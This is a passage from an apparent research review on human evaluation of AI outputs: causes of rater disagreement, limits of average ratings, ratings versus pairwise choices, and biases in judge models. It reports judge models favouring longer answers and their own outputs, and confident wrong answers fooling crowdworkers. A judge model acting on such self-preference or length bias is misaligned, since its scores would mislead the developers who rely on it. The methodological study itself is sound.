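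Better-paid, longer-term recruits can also give careless or dishonest ratings. AI companies hire contractors, often through staffing firms, to rate and criticise chatbot answers, and Cox (2026) describes their work for OpenAI in *Inside 'Project Lily'*. In September 2026, Cox reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI. One of them said that the work was joyless and that they had needed "a little boost". Another person, who had trained models for various AI companies, admitted either choosing outputs at random or deliberately picking the worst one. A few anonymous interviews can't show how common this behaviour is, but they do show that hiring people under contract, rather than through an open platform such as Mechanical Turk, doesn't guarantee honest ratings.

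### How copying an AI can raise agreement

Random clicking lowers agreement between raters, but their use of AI can raise it. Suppose that item quality has a variance of 0.5 and each rater's independent error has a variance of 0.5, so the correlation between raters is 0.50. Now suppose that 40% of ratings are copied from one chatbot, whose scores are as accurate as a person's. In 16% of pairs, both ratings are copied and therefore share the chatbot's error as well as the item's quality. This adds 0.16 × 0.5, or 0.08, to the covariance and raises the correlation from 0.50 to 0.58, even though no individual rating is more accurate.

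Even averaging a very large number of these ratings would leave 40% of the chatbot's error on each item. The problem is worse if the researcher uses the ratings to test a judge model built on the same chatbot, because the judge is then partly compared with itself.

The Prolific study supports the idea that AI makes answers more alike. Summaries that the classifier attributed to a language model scored 45.6% on a measure of similarity, compared with 27.1% for the others. They also kept more of the important keywords. AI help might therefore improve ratings on factual questions, but it defeats the purpose of a study meant to find out what people like.

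A sudden rise in agreement, with no change to the items or instructions, may mean that some raters are using chatbots. One check is to have several chatbots rate the same items and see whether some raters match one of them much more closely than they match other people, especially on items where the chatbot makes an obvious mistake.

### Different standards

Careful raters can differ in severity because one thinks a 5 should be rare and another gives it to anything without faults. This shows up as a gap between their scores in the same direction on nearly every item. Raters can also differ in how much of the scale they use, as one may spread scores from 1 to 5 while another stays between 3 and 4.

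Standards depend on what raters have recently seen. When Karpinska and colleagues showed workers only GPT-2's stories, the average score was 3.82 for coherence and 3.44 for relevance. When each story appeared beside a human-written one, GPT-2's averages fell to 3.39 and 2.70. The team suggested that repeatedly reading incoherent stories had made the first group more generous. Three English teachers who rated the stories said they needed to read 10 to 20 before their scores settled, but most crowdworkers rated only one or two. Practice items that cover the whole range of quality can help, as can having each rater score every system in the comparison.

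If the ratings already exist, the simplest correction is *per-rater standardisation*:

**standardised score = (rating − that rater's average) / that rater's standard deviation**

If a harsh rater scores three answers 1, 2 and 3 and a generous one scores them 3, 4 and 5, subtracting each rater's average turns both sets into −1, 0 and 1. This method works well when every rater has scored the same large set of items, or a random sample of it. Otherwise, it can remove the differences the study is meant to measure.

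When different people rate each system, standardising each rater's scores can remove a real difference between the systems. If system A's raters give it an average of 4.2 and system B's raters give it 3.6, standardising sets both averages to zero, whether the gap came from the raters or from the systems.

Standardising also hides how good the items are. One rater gives four answers 4, 4, 4 and 5, and another gives them 1, 1, 1 and 5. After standardisation, both have scores of −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 1.5, even though the second rater thought three of the answers were terrible, which a safety team would need to know.

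Correcting for raters' severity can add more error than it removes when each person rates only a few items. Suppose that severity has a variance of 0.3, item quality 0.6, and taste and momentary error together 0.7. A rater's average over *n* randomly chosen items reflects their severity plus an error with a variance of about 1.3/*n*, partly because the rater may have drawn unusually good or bad items. That variance is 0.43 with three items, which is more than the 0.3 the correction is meant to remove, but only 0.065 with 20 items. A worker who rated a single story can't be standardised, because their average is their only score.

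A *mixed-effects model* handles this better. It estimates item quality and rater severity together, so a rater who drew poor items doesn't look harsh as long as other people rated those items too. It also assumes that most raters are fairly typical, and pulls each estimate of severity towards the average when there is little evidence. If other raters have pinned down the quality of the items well, the model keeps this share of a rater's apparent harshness:

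**share kept = severity variance / (severity variance + other error variance / number of items)**

With the variances above, the estimated harshness of a rater who scores a point lower than others is 0.46 points after two items and 0.90 points after 20. But no model can separate a rater's harshness from a system's quality if each rater saw only one system and no two raters scored the same item.

The usual version of the model shifts all of a rater's scores by the same amount. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Nuanced Safety in Generative AI* that differences in how people use a scale are often more complicated than this, or than the shift and stretch that standardisation assumes. For example, a rater may be strict about false claims and relaxed about style, or may avoid only the lowest score. When a correction changes the order of two systems, the original scores from raters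 who saw both are worth checking.

### Unclear items and instructions

Sometimes raters disagree because they interpret the same question differently. The teachers who rated how "grammatically correct" GPT-2's stories were differed over slang, which one considered ungrammatical and another considered right for the story. The question included no instructions about slang. Labels such as "lowest" and "highest" at the ends of a scale also leave raters to decide much of what the scores mean. Karpinska and colleagues surveyed papers from 2018 to 2020 and found that 19 of the 24 with five-point scales labelled only the ends.

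Careless raters cause disagreement across all the items they rate, whereas unclear items or rules lead careful people, and often language models too, to disagree on the same few items. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, looked for this pattern by recoding texts from 14 political science studies. The tasks were yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a text contained negative campaigning, rather than five-point ratings. The three, all doctoral students, independently labelled 100 texts per study and did not discuss difficult cases. Thirteen language models followed the same written rules.

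Agreement among the three people varied widely by task, from an alpha of 0.869 for negative campaigning to −0.022 for emotive rhetoric. The models did well and badly on much the same tasks. The table's figures for the models exclude Mistral 7B, the oldest model, which did worse.

| Tasks | Alpha among people | Alpha between models and people |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with higher human agreement | 0.61 on average | 0.47 to 0.64 |
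| Seven with lower human agreement | 0.28 on average | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The models also matched human labels less often on the individual texts that people disagreed about. In the tasks with higher human agreement, they matched one person's label 89% of the time when the other two people agreed, but 66% of the time when those two were split.

Nakamura and colleagues then gave 165 crowdworkers 20 texts each, half from those the models had disagreed on most and half from those they had disagreed on least. The workers disagreed more on the texts that had divided the models, and on those that had divided the three authors. But they consistently agreed with the authors less than the models did. Unclear texts therefore explain part of the crowdworkers' disagreement, and less careful work probably explains some of the rest.

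The most useful experiment covered one task, deciding whether a text discussed an adversary's domestic politics. The team rewrote the rules with clearer definitions, lists of what to include and exclude, and advice on mixed cases. When the same three people labelled the same texts again, their alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64.

Some of that gain may have come from something other than the wording. The coders had written the new rules themselves and had seen the texts before, and no comparison group relabelled the texts under the old rules. However, most of the recent models, which retained nothing from the first attempt, also agreed better with the people under the new rules. Two small models got worse, perhaps because the longer instructions were harder for them to follow.

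A developer can apply this to five-point ratings by piloting about 50 items, reading the ones on which careful raters disagree most, and rewriting the instructions to cover them. A short description for each score helps, such as "3: answers the question but leaves out something important". Checking where several language models disagree is an inexpensive way to find more items to review, though models with similar training may all miss the same ambiguity.

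Nakamura and colleagues warn that a rule to label all unclear texts "no" may raise agreement but make the labels less valid. A rule that caps every answer longer than 200 words at 3 would do the same to ratings.

### Real differences in taste

Even careful people who understand the question the same way sometimes disagree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied this disagreement in *Diverging Preferences*, using two large collections of human judgments about chatbot answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five people rated the helpfulness of two answers to each of 12,000 prompts, giving each answer a score from 1 to 5. In MultiPref, four people chose between two answers to each of 10,000 prompts and said whether their choice was slightly or significantly better.

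The team counted a rater in HelpSteer2 as preferring whichever answer they scored higher. After the team set aside cases in which nobody had more than a slight preference, raters preferred opposite answers in 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of the MultiPref pairs. Severity can't explain this, because it cancels out when the same person scores both answers.

To find out why raters disagreed, the researchers read 100 of these pairs from each collection and listed ten causes. Three of them then assigned causes to 50 new pairs from each. The table shows the main ones, leaving out disputes over whether and how a chatbot should refuse a request. The columns don't add up to 100% because a pair could have several causes.

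| Apparent cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable meaning | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

More than 75% of the disagreements involved personal preferences or different interpretations of a vague prompt. One vague prompt told the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One answer described the server and the other imitated its command line, and both interpretations were reasonable.

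This is good evidence that taste matters, but it does not measure how much. The researchers inferred the causes from the text and did not ask the raters for their reasons. If one answer is much longer than the other, length is a plausible explanation for a disagreement even when the real cause was a rater who had read neither. Two people who click at random on a five-point scale will prefer opposite answers 32% of the time, and nothing in the answers would reveal that the clicks were random. Asking the same people to rate a sample of the pairs again would have shown how many of the opposing preferences were stable.

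Many datasets do not show such disagreement. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the examples on which raters disagreed most. Leaving them out is sensible if the disagreement is error, but if it reflects taste, the remaining examples overstate how much people agree.

Comparing groups of raters is another way to look for real disagreement. Mishra and colleagues analysed ratings of AI-generated images, each shown with its prompt, on a scale from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful). The raters came from 30 combinations of five ethnic groups, three age groups and two genders. Five experts, who followed written guidelines, separately labelled each image safe or unsafe.

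The team checked whether experts were more likely to call an image unsafe with each step up in a group's rating. This relationship was weaker for Latinx and East Asian raters than for the other groups. Experts were not consistently more likely to call an image unsafe when East Asian raters gave it a 3 than when they gave it a 1. On a broader measure, however, both groups separated safe images from unsafe ones about as well as the others did.

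Severity alone is unlikely to explain the groups' results. In the team's simulations, raters who shifted many of their scores downwards still did nearly as well on the step-by-step measure. The groups' results also depended on the type of harm. Latinx raters followed the experts least closely on sexual images, and East Asian raters on violent ones.

It is harder to tell whether these groups use the middle of the scale differently or see harm differently. Mishra and colleagues assume that each image has one true level of severity and use the experts' labels as a guide to it. They acknowledge that this limits how far they can separate perception from use of the scale. A group that has good reasons to find different images harmful will look unresponsive by this measure, and giving its ratings less weight would remove a real difference of opinion.

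When raters disagree because their tastes differ, it is better to recruit raters who resemble the people who will use the system, report the distribution of scores as well as the average, and show results separately for any large groups that differ. More training and stricter filtering are the wrong remedies for this kind of disagreement.

### Tests that separate the causes

Repeat ratings are the most informative test. If people rate some items a second time, a researcher can calculate three covariances and recover all four parts of the model:

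| Pairs of ratings | What they share | Covariance in an invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Different people, same item | Item quality | 0.5 |
| Same person, different items | Severity | 0.2 |
| Same person, same item, twice | Item quality, severity and taste | 1.0 |

Taste then has a variance of 1.0 − 0.5 − 0.2, or 0.3. If the total variance of the ratings is 1.4, the remaining 0.4 is momentary error. The calculation requires items to be assigned to raters at random, and enough time between the two ratings for people to forget their first score. It also doesn't detect raters who always click 4 or copy the same chatbot both times, because their scores are perfectly consistent. Researchers should check separately that each rater's scores vary with the items and are not copied.

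Karpinska and colleagues ran a small version of this test. They asked two of the teachers to rate 60 stories again without seeing their first scores, then discuss those on which they still differed. In about 20% of cases, one teacher disagreed with their own earlier score because of a lapse of judgment. Other disagreements came from missing background knowledge or from unclear rules, such as those about slang. Discussion brought the teachers to a consensus on 80% of the stories, though this may also mean that one person gave way. The researchers attributed the remaining differences to strictness. They had picked the stories with the most disagreement and left out likability as too subjective, so these proportions don't describe ordinary items or matters of taste.

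The best way to test whether the instructions cause disagreement is to assign raters at random to the old or new wording. Asking the same people to rate everything again, as in the political science experiment, mixes the effect of the wording with the effect of practice.

A two-peaked distribution of scores, with many 1s and 5s but few 3s, suggests that raters fall into two camps or that the item has two meanings. A one-line explanation from each rater often shows which. Identifying this pattern reliably takes many raters, because a few can split by chance. If opinion has a single peak, with 10% 1s, 20% 2s, 40% 3s, 20% 4s and 10% 5s, three raters would still split into scores above and below 3, with nobody choosing 3, on about 16% of items. With ten raters, this would happen on fewer than 1%.

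Differences between groups need confirmation from new raters. If a researcher compares 30 groups with the overall average and uses the usual 5% threshold, one or two will seem to differ by chance alone.

| Test | Careless work | Different standards | Unclear item or instructions | Real difference in taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same person rates the item again | The score changes unpredictably, unless the rater always clicks the same number or copies an AI | The score is similar, and the rater is above or below others on nearly all items | The score may be similar or may change with the rater's reading of the item | The score is similar, and the rater is above others on some items and below them on others |
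| Some raters get clearer instructions | Little changes | The gaps narrow if the instructions describe each score | Disagreement falls, mainly on the unclear items | Disagreement remains, unless the instructions dictate the answer |
| Many raters score one item | Scores are scattered, or bunch at a favourite number whatever the item | Scores usually form one broad peak | Scores may form two peaks, one for each reading | Scores may form two peaks, one for each camp |
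| New raters from the same groups score the items | Differences between groups usually disappear | One group is higher by a similar amount on all items | Groups differ where they read the wording differently, and clearer wording removes the gap | Groups differ again on the same kinds of item, even with clear wording |

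## Whether an average rating measures what people prefer

Even when raters work carefully, understand the question and agree closely, their average scores can favour a system that most of them like less. *Human preference* here means which of two outputs people from a specific population would choose when asked a specific question. An average rating matches that preference only under certain assumptions about the scores and the people who give them.

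### What averaging assumes

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, use ideas from economics to set out the assumptions behind ranking systems by average score. They treat a system as a lottery, since nobody knows how good its next output will be, and call a rater's opinion of an output its *utility*. Ranking by average score then makes sense if each rater prefers the system with the higher average utility, scores from 1 to 5 measure utility, and different raters' scores are comparable.

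A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that people rank lotteries by average utility if their preferences meet four conditions. One is that mixing the same third lottery into both options, in equal proportion, doesn't change which option they prefer. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that preferences between language models often don't meet this condition. A company may prefer one chatbot to another, but if both start to produce offensive text occasionally, it may be unable to use either and so have no preference. An average rating barely reflects such failures, since one rating of 1 among 999 ratings of 5 lowers the average by only 0.004 points.

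Averaging also treats the steps between scores as equal. Suppose a rater gives useless output a 1 and usable output a 2, and sees little difference between a 4 and a 5. On a scale from 0 to 10, the five scores might be worth 0, 6, 8, 9 and 10 to this rater. If system A gets 1s and 5s equally often and system B gets 2s and 3s equally often, A has the higher mean rating (3.0 against 2.5), but B is worth more to the rater on average (7 against 5). Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a 2019 survey in which 31 of 38 papers treated the steps as equal and only one justified doing so.

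Researchers can check whether unequal steps between scores could change which of A and B has the higher average. If A's share of ratings at or above each score from 2 to 5 is at least as large as B's, B can't have the higher average, however the steps are spaced. In the example, A has more 5s but B has more scores of 2 or above, so which one has the higher average depends on the spacing.

Even if the steps between ratings are equal, raters have to round. In Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's model, a rater judges utility on a continuous range from 0 to 5 and rounds up. If all of system A's outputs have a utility of 3.1, they all get a 4. If half of system B's outputs have a utility of 2.9 and the other half 4.0, half get a 3 and half get a 4. A then has a higher mean rating than B (4.0 against 3.5), although its average utility is lower (3.1 against 3.45).

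This reversal can only happen when the systems' average utilities are less than a point apart, which is common, and when outputs cluster at particular points between whole scores. If the quality raters perceive follows a bell curve that has a standard deviation of half a point and sits away from the ends of the scale, rounding up adds almost exactly half a point to every system's average, so the comparison hardly changes. The top of the scale is a more practical worry, because a rater who gives a good answer a 5 cannot score an excellent one higher.

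Averaging across people assumes that a one-point difference means the same to each of them. If the same person scores both systems, their severity cancels out, but the range of scores they use does not. Someone who gives one system a 1 and the other a 5 has four times as much influence on the difference as someone who gives them a 3 and a 4. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, the share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10% for one rater to 81% for another.

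Ethayarajh and Jurafsky draw on Craig Boutilier's 2003 proof that averaging across people is valid if they all agree on the best and worst possible outcomes and give those outcomes the same values. A translation study can come close to meeting this condition by showing raters a correct and an incorrect translation, but a study of stories cannot, because stories can be excellent in too many different ways.

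### A higher average for the less popular system

In this invented example, three raters score answers from systems A and B to three prompts. Each cell shows A's score, then B's.

| Prompt | First rater | Second rater | Third rater | Raters who prefer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 5 | 3, 4 | 5, 2 | 2 of 3 |
| 2 | 3, 4 | 4, 5 | 4, 1 | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | 4, 5 | 4, 5 | 5, 2 | 2 of 3 |

System A has a higher mean rating than System B, 4.0 against 3.7, but two of the three raters score B one point higher on every prompt. The third rater scores A three points higher. Standardising each rater's scores would put B ahead by about 0.3 standard deviations, so the winner depends on whether the scores are standardised, a choice that many papers don't explain.

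The third rater's gaps may be so large because that rater noticed false claims that the others missed, in which case the mean is the better guide to quality. But if the rater simply likes extreme scores, the majority is the better guide to preference.

Counting wins can also mislead. As Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note, people may reject a system that wins most comparisons if it sometimes fails catastrophically. Suppose all of system A's answers deserve a 4, while system B's deserve a 5 on 70% of prompts and a 1 on the rest. B wins 70% of the comparisons, but its mean rating is 3.8, lower than A's, and few people would want a chatbot that gives terrible answers to 30% of prompts.

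### Asking people about whole systems

For open-ended tasks, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose *system-level probabilistic assessment*. Each person reads several outputs from each system, preferably for the same prompts, and then states the percentage chance that system X is better than system Y. People decide for themselves how much one very bad output should count against several good ones. The researcher can also ask for the chance that Y is better than X, and exclude anyone whose two answers add up to more than 110%. The researcher then tests whether the average answer differs from 50%.

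In a test of the method, 90 crowdworkers read stories by a human writer and by four sizes of GPT-3, which from smallest to largest were Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci. Each person read stories for five prompts, rated them from 1 to 5 and compared the systems. An asterisk marks a difference that was statistically significant at the 10% level after correction for multiple comparisons.

| First and second system | Expected result | Average stated chance that the first is better | First system's lead in mean rating |
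|---|---|---|---|
| Babbage and Ada | Babbage better | 68.8%* | 0.64* |
| Curie and Babbage | Curie better | 63.0%* | 0.32 |
| Davinci and Curie | Davinci better | 57.5%* | 0.24 |
| Ada and human | Human better | 42.0%* | −0.82* |
| Human and Davinci | No difference | 54.4% | −0.39* |

The new method gave all five expected results and the ratings gave two, which is encouraging for the new method but weaker evidence against ratings than it seems. The ratings put all four sizes of GPT-3 in the expected order, though two of the gaps between sizes weren't statistically significant. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that low statistical power can't explain this, because their tests had a power close to 1 for differences of the size they observed. But tests with that much power would normally have found those differences significant. The expectation of no difference between Davinci and the human writer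 is also doubtful. It comes from a study in which people couldn't tell which texts a human had written, and people may still prefer one text to another when they can't tell who wrote them.

The method has limits, as its inventors acknowledge. It doesn't measure how much better one system is, and some people struggle with probabilities. An average of 60% is also ambiguous, because everyone may lean slightly towards X, or 60% of people may be certain that X is better and the other 40% certain that it is worse.

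### Whether people agree more when they compare outputs

A more common alternative to ratings is *pairwise choice*, in which a person sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. This avoids any assumption about the steps on a scale. Several teams have collected both ratings and pairwise choices.

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, had 16 university students rate 800 translations from 1 to 5, while 14 others chose between the same translations in pairs. Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018), in *RankME*, had three crowdworkers rate each of 300 short generated texts, and tried three rating methods. The first was a six-point scale. The second was *magnitude estimation*, in which a worker gives a text twice the score of a fixed reference text if it seems twice as good.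 In the third, their own RankME method, workers do this for all the systems' texts together.

The largest recent comparison, in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues, 2025), covers answers that people and the language model GPT-4o wrote using retrieved documents. 420 Prolific workers made 47,320 pairwise judgments. Five workers compared each pair on seven questions, such as which answer was easier to follow. In a smaller pilot, five workers rated each of 47 answers on four-point scales.

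| Study | Measure of agreement | Separate ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreutzer and colleagues | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.23, or 0.28 after standardising | 0.24 |
| Novikova and colleagues, overall quality | Intraclass correlation | 0.41 | 0.68 with RankME |
| Gienapp and colleagues, average of seven questions | Krippendorff's alpha after removing weak raters | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* | Correlation between each rater's ranking and the consensus | 0.71 to 0.87 | 0.78 to 0.92 |

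Comparisons did better in three of the four studies, but the comparing itself was not always the reason. Magnitude estimation without the ranking raised Novikova and colleagues' figure from 0.41 to 0.60. Asking about one quality at a time mattered even more. When workers judged three qualities in the same task, the intraclass correlation for overall quality was between 0.02 and 0.22 with every method.

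In Gienapp and colleagues' study, alpha for pairwise comparisons was only 0.19 before they removed roughly the weakest quarter of workers using the MACE method, which favours raters who agree with others. Alpha for ratings was only 0.21 even after the same filtering, so comparisons were probably more reliable, although the rating pilot was small. On about a fifth of the pairs, workers reached no majority on most of the questions. Three members of the research team judged 30 of these pairs and did not agree reliably either.

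Pairwise agreement also depends heavily on which pairs a study uses. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports an average kappa of 0.85, which is high partly because the items in many of its pairs differed widely in quality. Comparing two similar systems would produce many pairs that are harder to judge.

People are inconsistent in their choices too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants judged 75 pairs of chatbot answers a second time and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of them. They repeated their choice in 73.9% of pairs where they had first called one answer much better, and in 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. Kreutzer and colleagues found that individuals were somewhat more consistent in pairwise choices (an alpha of 0.51) than in ratings (0.40), but the difference was not statistically significant.

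Some people may have no settled preference that either method could measure. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined cases in which a person gave different scores to identical content, and attributed about a third of them to preferences people had formed on the spot.

### When ratings and choices disagree

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 and pairwise choices for 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. They treated the higher-rated answer in each pair as the one preferred by rating.

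| Ratings ↓ / Pairwise choice → | Equal | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| First answer | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Second answer | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two methods gave the same result for only 40.6% of pairs, compared with 33% expected by chance. In most of the mismatches, just one method produced a tie. The methods favoured opposite answers in 14.2% of pairs, or about a third of those in which both produced a winner.

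Much of the disagreement between ratings and choices may be ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues also compared one person's pairwise choices with the combined choices of three others, giving half credit when only one side called the answers equal, and found 62.7% agreement. Under the same rule, agreement between ratings and choices was 63.1%. This suggests that changing the method added little disagreement, though the comparison is rough because the two figures may combine different numbers of judgments.

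In a study by Bansal and colleagues, one system looked better than another when people chose between answers, but not when they rated them. The researchers built two versions of Alpaca that each used a reward model to pick the best of 64 answers. One reward model was trained on ratings and the other on pairwise choices. They measured how often each version beat an older OpenAI model on 553 prompts. When people chose between answers, the choice-trained version's win rate was 11.2 percentage points higher than the original Alpaca's, and the rating-trained version's was 5.3 points higher. When people rated answers, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively. That 0.7-point gap is well within random error for 553 prompts, so the ratings didn't clearly reverse the order.

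Novikova and colleagues saw a similar loss of detail when their six-point scale couldn't separate the two best systems on overall quality, though RankME could. The wording of the question can matter as much as the method. *Findings of the E2E NLG Challenge* (2018) used RankME in a larger evaluation, where one system won on naturalness and another on quality.

In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues compared five-point ratings, pairwise choice, yes-or-no judgments and best-worst scaling, in which people pick the best and worst of four texts. Five participants used each method, and all of them judged the same eight texts from four language models. GPT-4 came first with every method. Luminous Base came second with pairwise choice, but Llama 2 came second overall with the other three. The model rankings from pairwise choice and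 best-worst scaling had no correlation, though with only four models, a different order for just three pairs is enough to produce that result. Five people per method are too few to show which ranking of the middle models was right.

In that study, rating took 26 minutes per person and pairwise choice took 61, mainly because eight texts make 28 pairs. Twenty texts would make 190. Gienapp and colleagues' total costs work out at about 8 cents per pairwise judgment and 12 cents per rating. Ranking six answers to one question would therefore cost about $5.80 if five workers compared every pair and $3.70 if five workers rated every answer.

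Ratings of small parts can also miss a preference for the whole. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), people who scored annotations sentence by sentence agreed about equally with an AI's and a human's. But when asked which set they preferred overall, 43.9% chose the AI's, apparently because of its style and structure, and 23.4% chose the human's.

### What ratings show that choices don't

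The best argument for ratings is that they measure how good each output is. A 60% win rate could come from comparing two excellent systems or two useless ones. Kreutzer and colleagues note that a tie in a pairwise task doesn't show whether both translations are good or both are bad. Two scores of 1 would show that both are bad. A developer deciding whether to release a medical chatbot needs to know if its answers are bad.

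Ratings also make it easier to add a new system, because it doesn't have to be compared with every old one. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recount that the main annual machine translation competition used rankings until 2016, then tried scores from 0 to 100. The two methods produced very similar rankings of systems, and the organisers adopted scores in 2017, partly because scores measure absolute quality.

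But scores from separate studies are comparable only if raters apply the same standards, and those standards shift with what raters have recently seen, as they did in Karpinska and colleagues' study. A new study can check for such shifts by having its raters score some outputs from the old one.

Pairwise forms can recover some of the missing information. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) gave annotators separate options for a tie and for "both bad / cannot judge", although the second option doesn't distinguish a bad pair from one the annotator couldn't judge. Most studies would do better to show two answers side by side, ask for a rating of each, and then ask which one the person would choose. The ratings show whether either answer is good enough, and the choice shows which one the person prefers when both get the same score.

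### When people prefer the less accurate answer

A stable, widely shared preference can still be for the answer with more mistakes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowdworkers to rate 900 texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality and another to mark ten kinds of error. Refusals of reasonable requests were associated with the largest drop in quality scores, and factual errors with a much smaller one.

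In a second experiment, hidden instructions made language models write in a confident or a cautious style. Crowdworkers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked factual errors. The researchers also carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The table omits cases where the model refused to answer.

| Style of answer | Factual errors according to crowdworkers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
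|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

In a study by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers thought the confident answers had the fewest errors, while the researchers found the most errors in them. Using more crowdworkers per answer would not have fixed this, because the crowdworkers shared a tendency to trust a confident tone. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68), though Hosking and colleagues caution that good answers may seem more assertive because they are good.

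The researchers' sample had only about 60 answers per style, so their ordering of the three styles is uncertain. The researchers also knew what they were testing. But the difference between their error rate for confident answers and the crowdworkers' is too large to be due to chance.

Citations can make an answer look trustworthy, much as a confident tone does. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed users' choices between answers from chatbots with web search. Citations that supported a claim made an answer more popular (coefficient 0.29), but irrelevant citations had almost the same effect (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

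Other users judge citations more carefully. In *SciArena* (2025), which covers questions about scientific literature, people clearly preferred relevant citations that matched the text. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people favoured answers with fewer but more varied citations, and penalised mismatches between the citations in the text and the reference list. People who ask about research papers may be more likely to check references, so preferences found in one audience may not apply to another.

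A proxy that measures correctness perfectly can still rank two systems in the wrong order of preference, even if people notice every mistake. Suppose systems A and B both answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, only A is correct on another 20, and only B is correct on the last 10. The proxy puts A ahead, 90 to 80. If people always choose a correct answer over a wrong one, but prefer B's clearer layout on 49 of the 70 questions both get right and A's answer on the other 21, they choose B on 59 questions and A on 41.

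In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people compared 96 pairs of conversations that a judge model had also scored for correctness. They called 39 pairs equally good. In the other 57, they preferred the conversation with the higher correctness score 41 times, or 72%. In the remaining 16, the judge model may have been wrong, people may have missed errors, or they may have reasonably preferred something other than correctness. To find out which, a researcher needs someone qualified to check the facts and a separate record of which answer people would choose.

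## How automatic scores go wrong, and how to judge them against imperfect human ratings

An automatic score can have three faults. *Proxy noise* is random error, which averages out over repeated runs or more items. *Proxy bias* is systematic error, such as extra points for long answers, which does not average out. A *missing dimension* is something people care about that the proxy doesn't measure, such as a clear layout when the proxy checks only correctness. Human ratings also contain errors, which can make a good proxy look bad.

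### Proxy noise

Suppose a judge model scores the same answer five times and gives it 4, 3, 4, 4 and 5. The answer hasn't changed, so the differences are noise. The scores have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, and averaging five runs would cut the typical error to 0.3. A researcher can test for noise across a dataset by scoring every output twice under the same conditions and correlating the two sets of scores. If they correlate at 0.90, a single run has a reliability of 0.90.

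*ReFigBench* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used repeated scoring runs to check a comparison of AI agents that rebuild scientific figures as editable PowerPoint slides. The language model GPT-5.4 gave 10,000 slides scores out of 100 in three separate runs. In the first run, a specialised set of slide-making tools raised one agent's scores by 3.2 points and lowered another's by 2.2. Every statistically significant effect of the tools went in the same direction in all three runs, so noise between runs is unlikely to explain these effects.

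Repeated runs don't reveal all random error. BLEU, the word-matching metric, gives an output the same score every time, so repeated runs show no error. It may still score one good answer too low because the writer happened to choose different words from the reference, and another too high because the words matched by chance. Such errors average out over many items but not over repeated runs.

A tougher test is whether a judge's scores stay consistent when the rating scale changes, which shouldn't matter. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six judge models score the same items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. They converted the scores to a common range and measured each judge's consistency across the three scales with an intraclass correlation. The average was 0.96 for moral judgments but only 0.74 for open-ended chatbot answers, where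 the small model Mistral 7B reached 0.48. The judges ran at a setting that makes their output vary from run to run, so some of this inconsistency would have appeared even without a change of scale.

### Proxy bias

If a judge model adds 0.3 points for every extra 100 words, a system whose answers are 200 words longer gets an unearned lead of 0.6 points, and adding more items to the study does not shrink it. To look for such a bias, a researcher can subtract the average human rating from the automatic score on each item, then check whether the gap changes with the answer's length, style or source. Li and colleagues' review of earlier work reports that judge models tend to favour longer answers, options that come later in a list, fluent style over accuracy, and text from the same model.

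This test finds only errors that human raters don't share. If raters also overrate long answers, the gap between proxy scores and human ratings may not change with length. A more direct test is to pad the same answers with sentences that add no information and score them again.

An error linked to one AI system may also come from how a study presents the outputs to raters. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) tested an automatic benchmark that scores long AI-written research reports. Experts tended to rank reports from one of the six systems, Elicit, lower than the benchmark did. The rank correlation between the benchmark and the experts across systems was 0.40 with Elicit and 0.70 without it. The researchers had put all the reports into one format, which they suspect made Elicit's reports less appealing than in their original layout.

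### Separating self-preference from poor judgment

Judge models often choose their own answers over better ones. This may reflect a bias towards their own output, but a model that gets a question wrong may also fail to identify the right answer, and might have chosen the same wrong answer if another model had written it.

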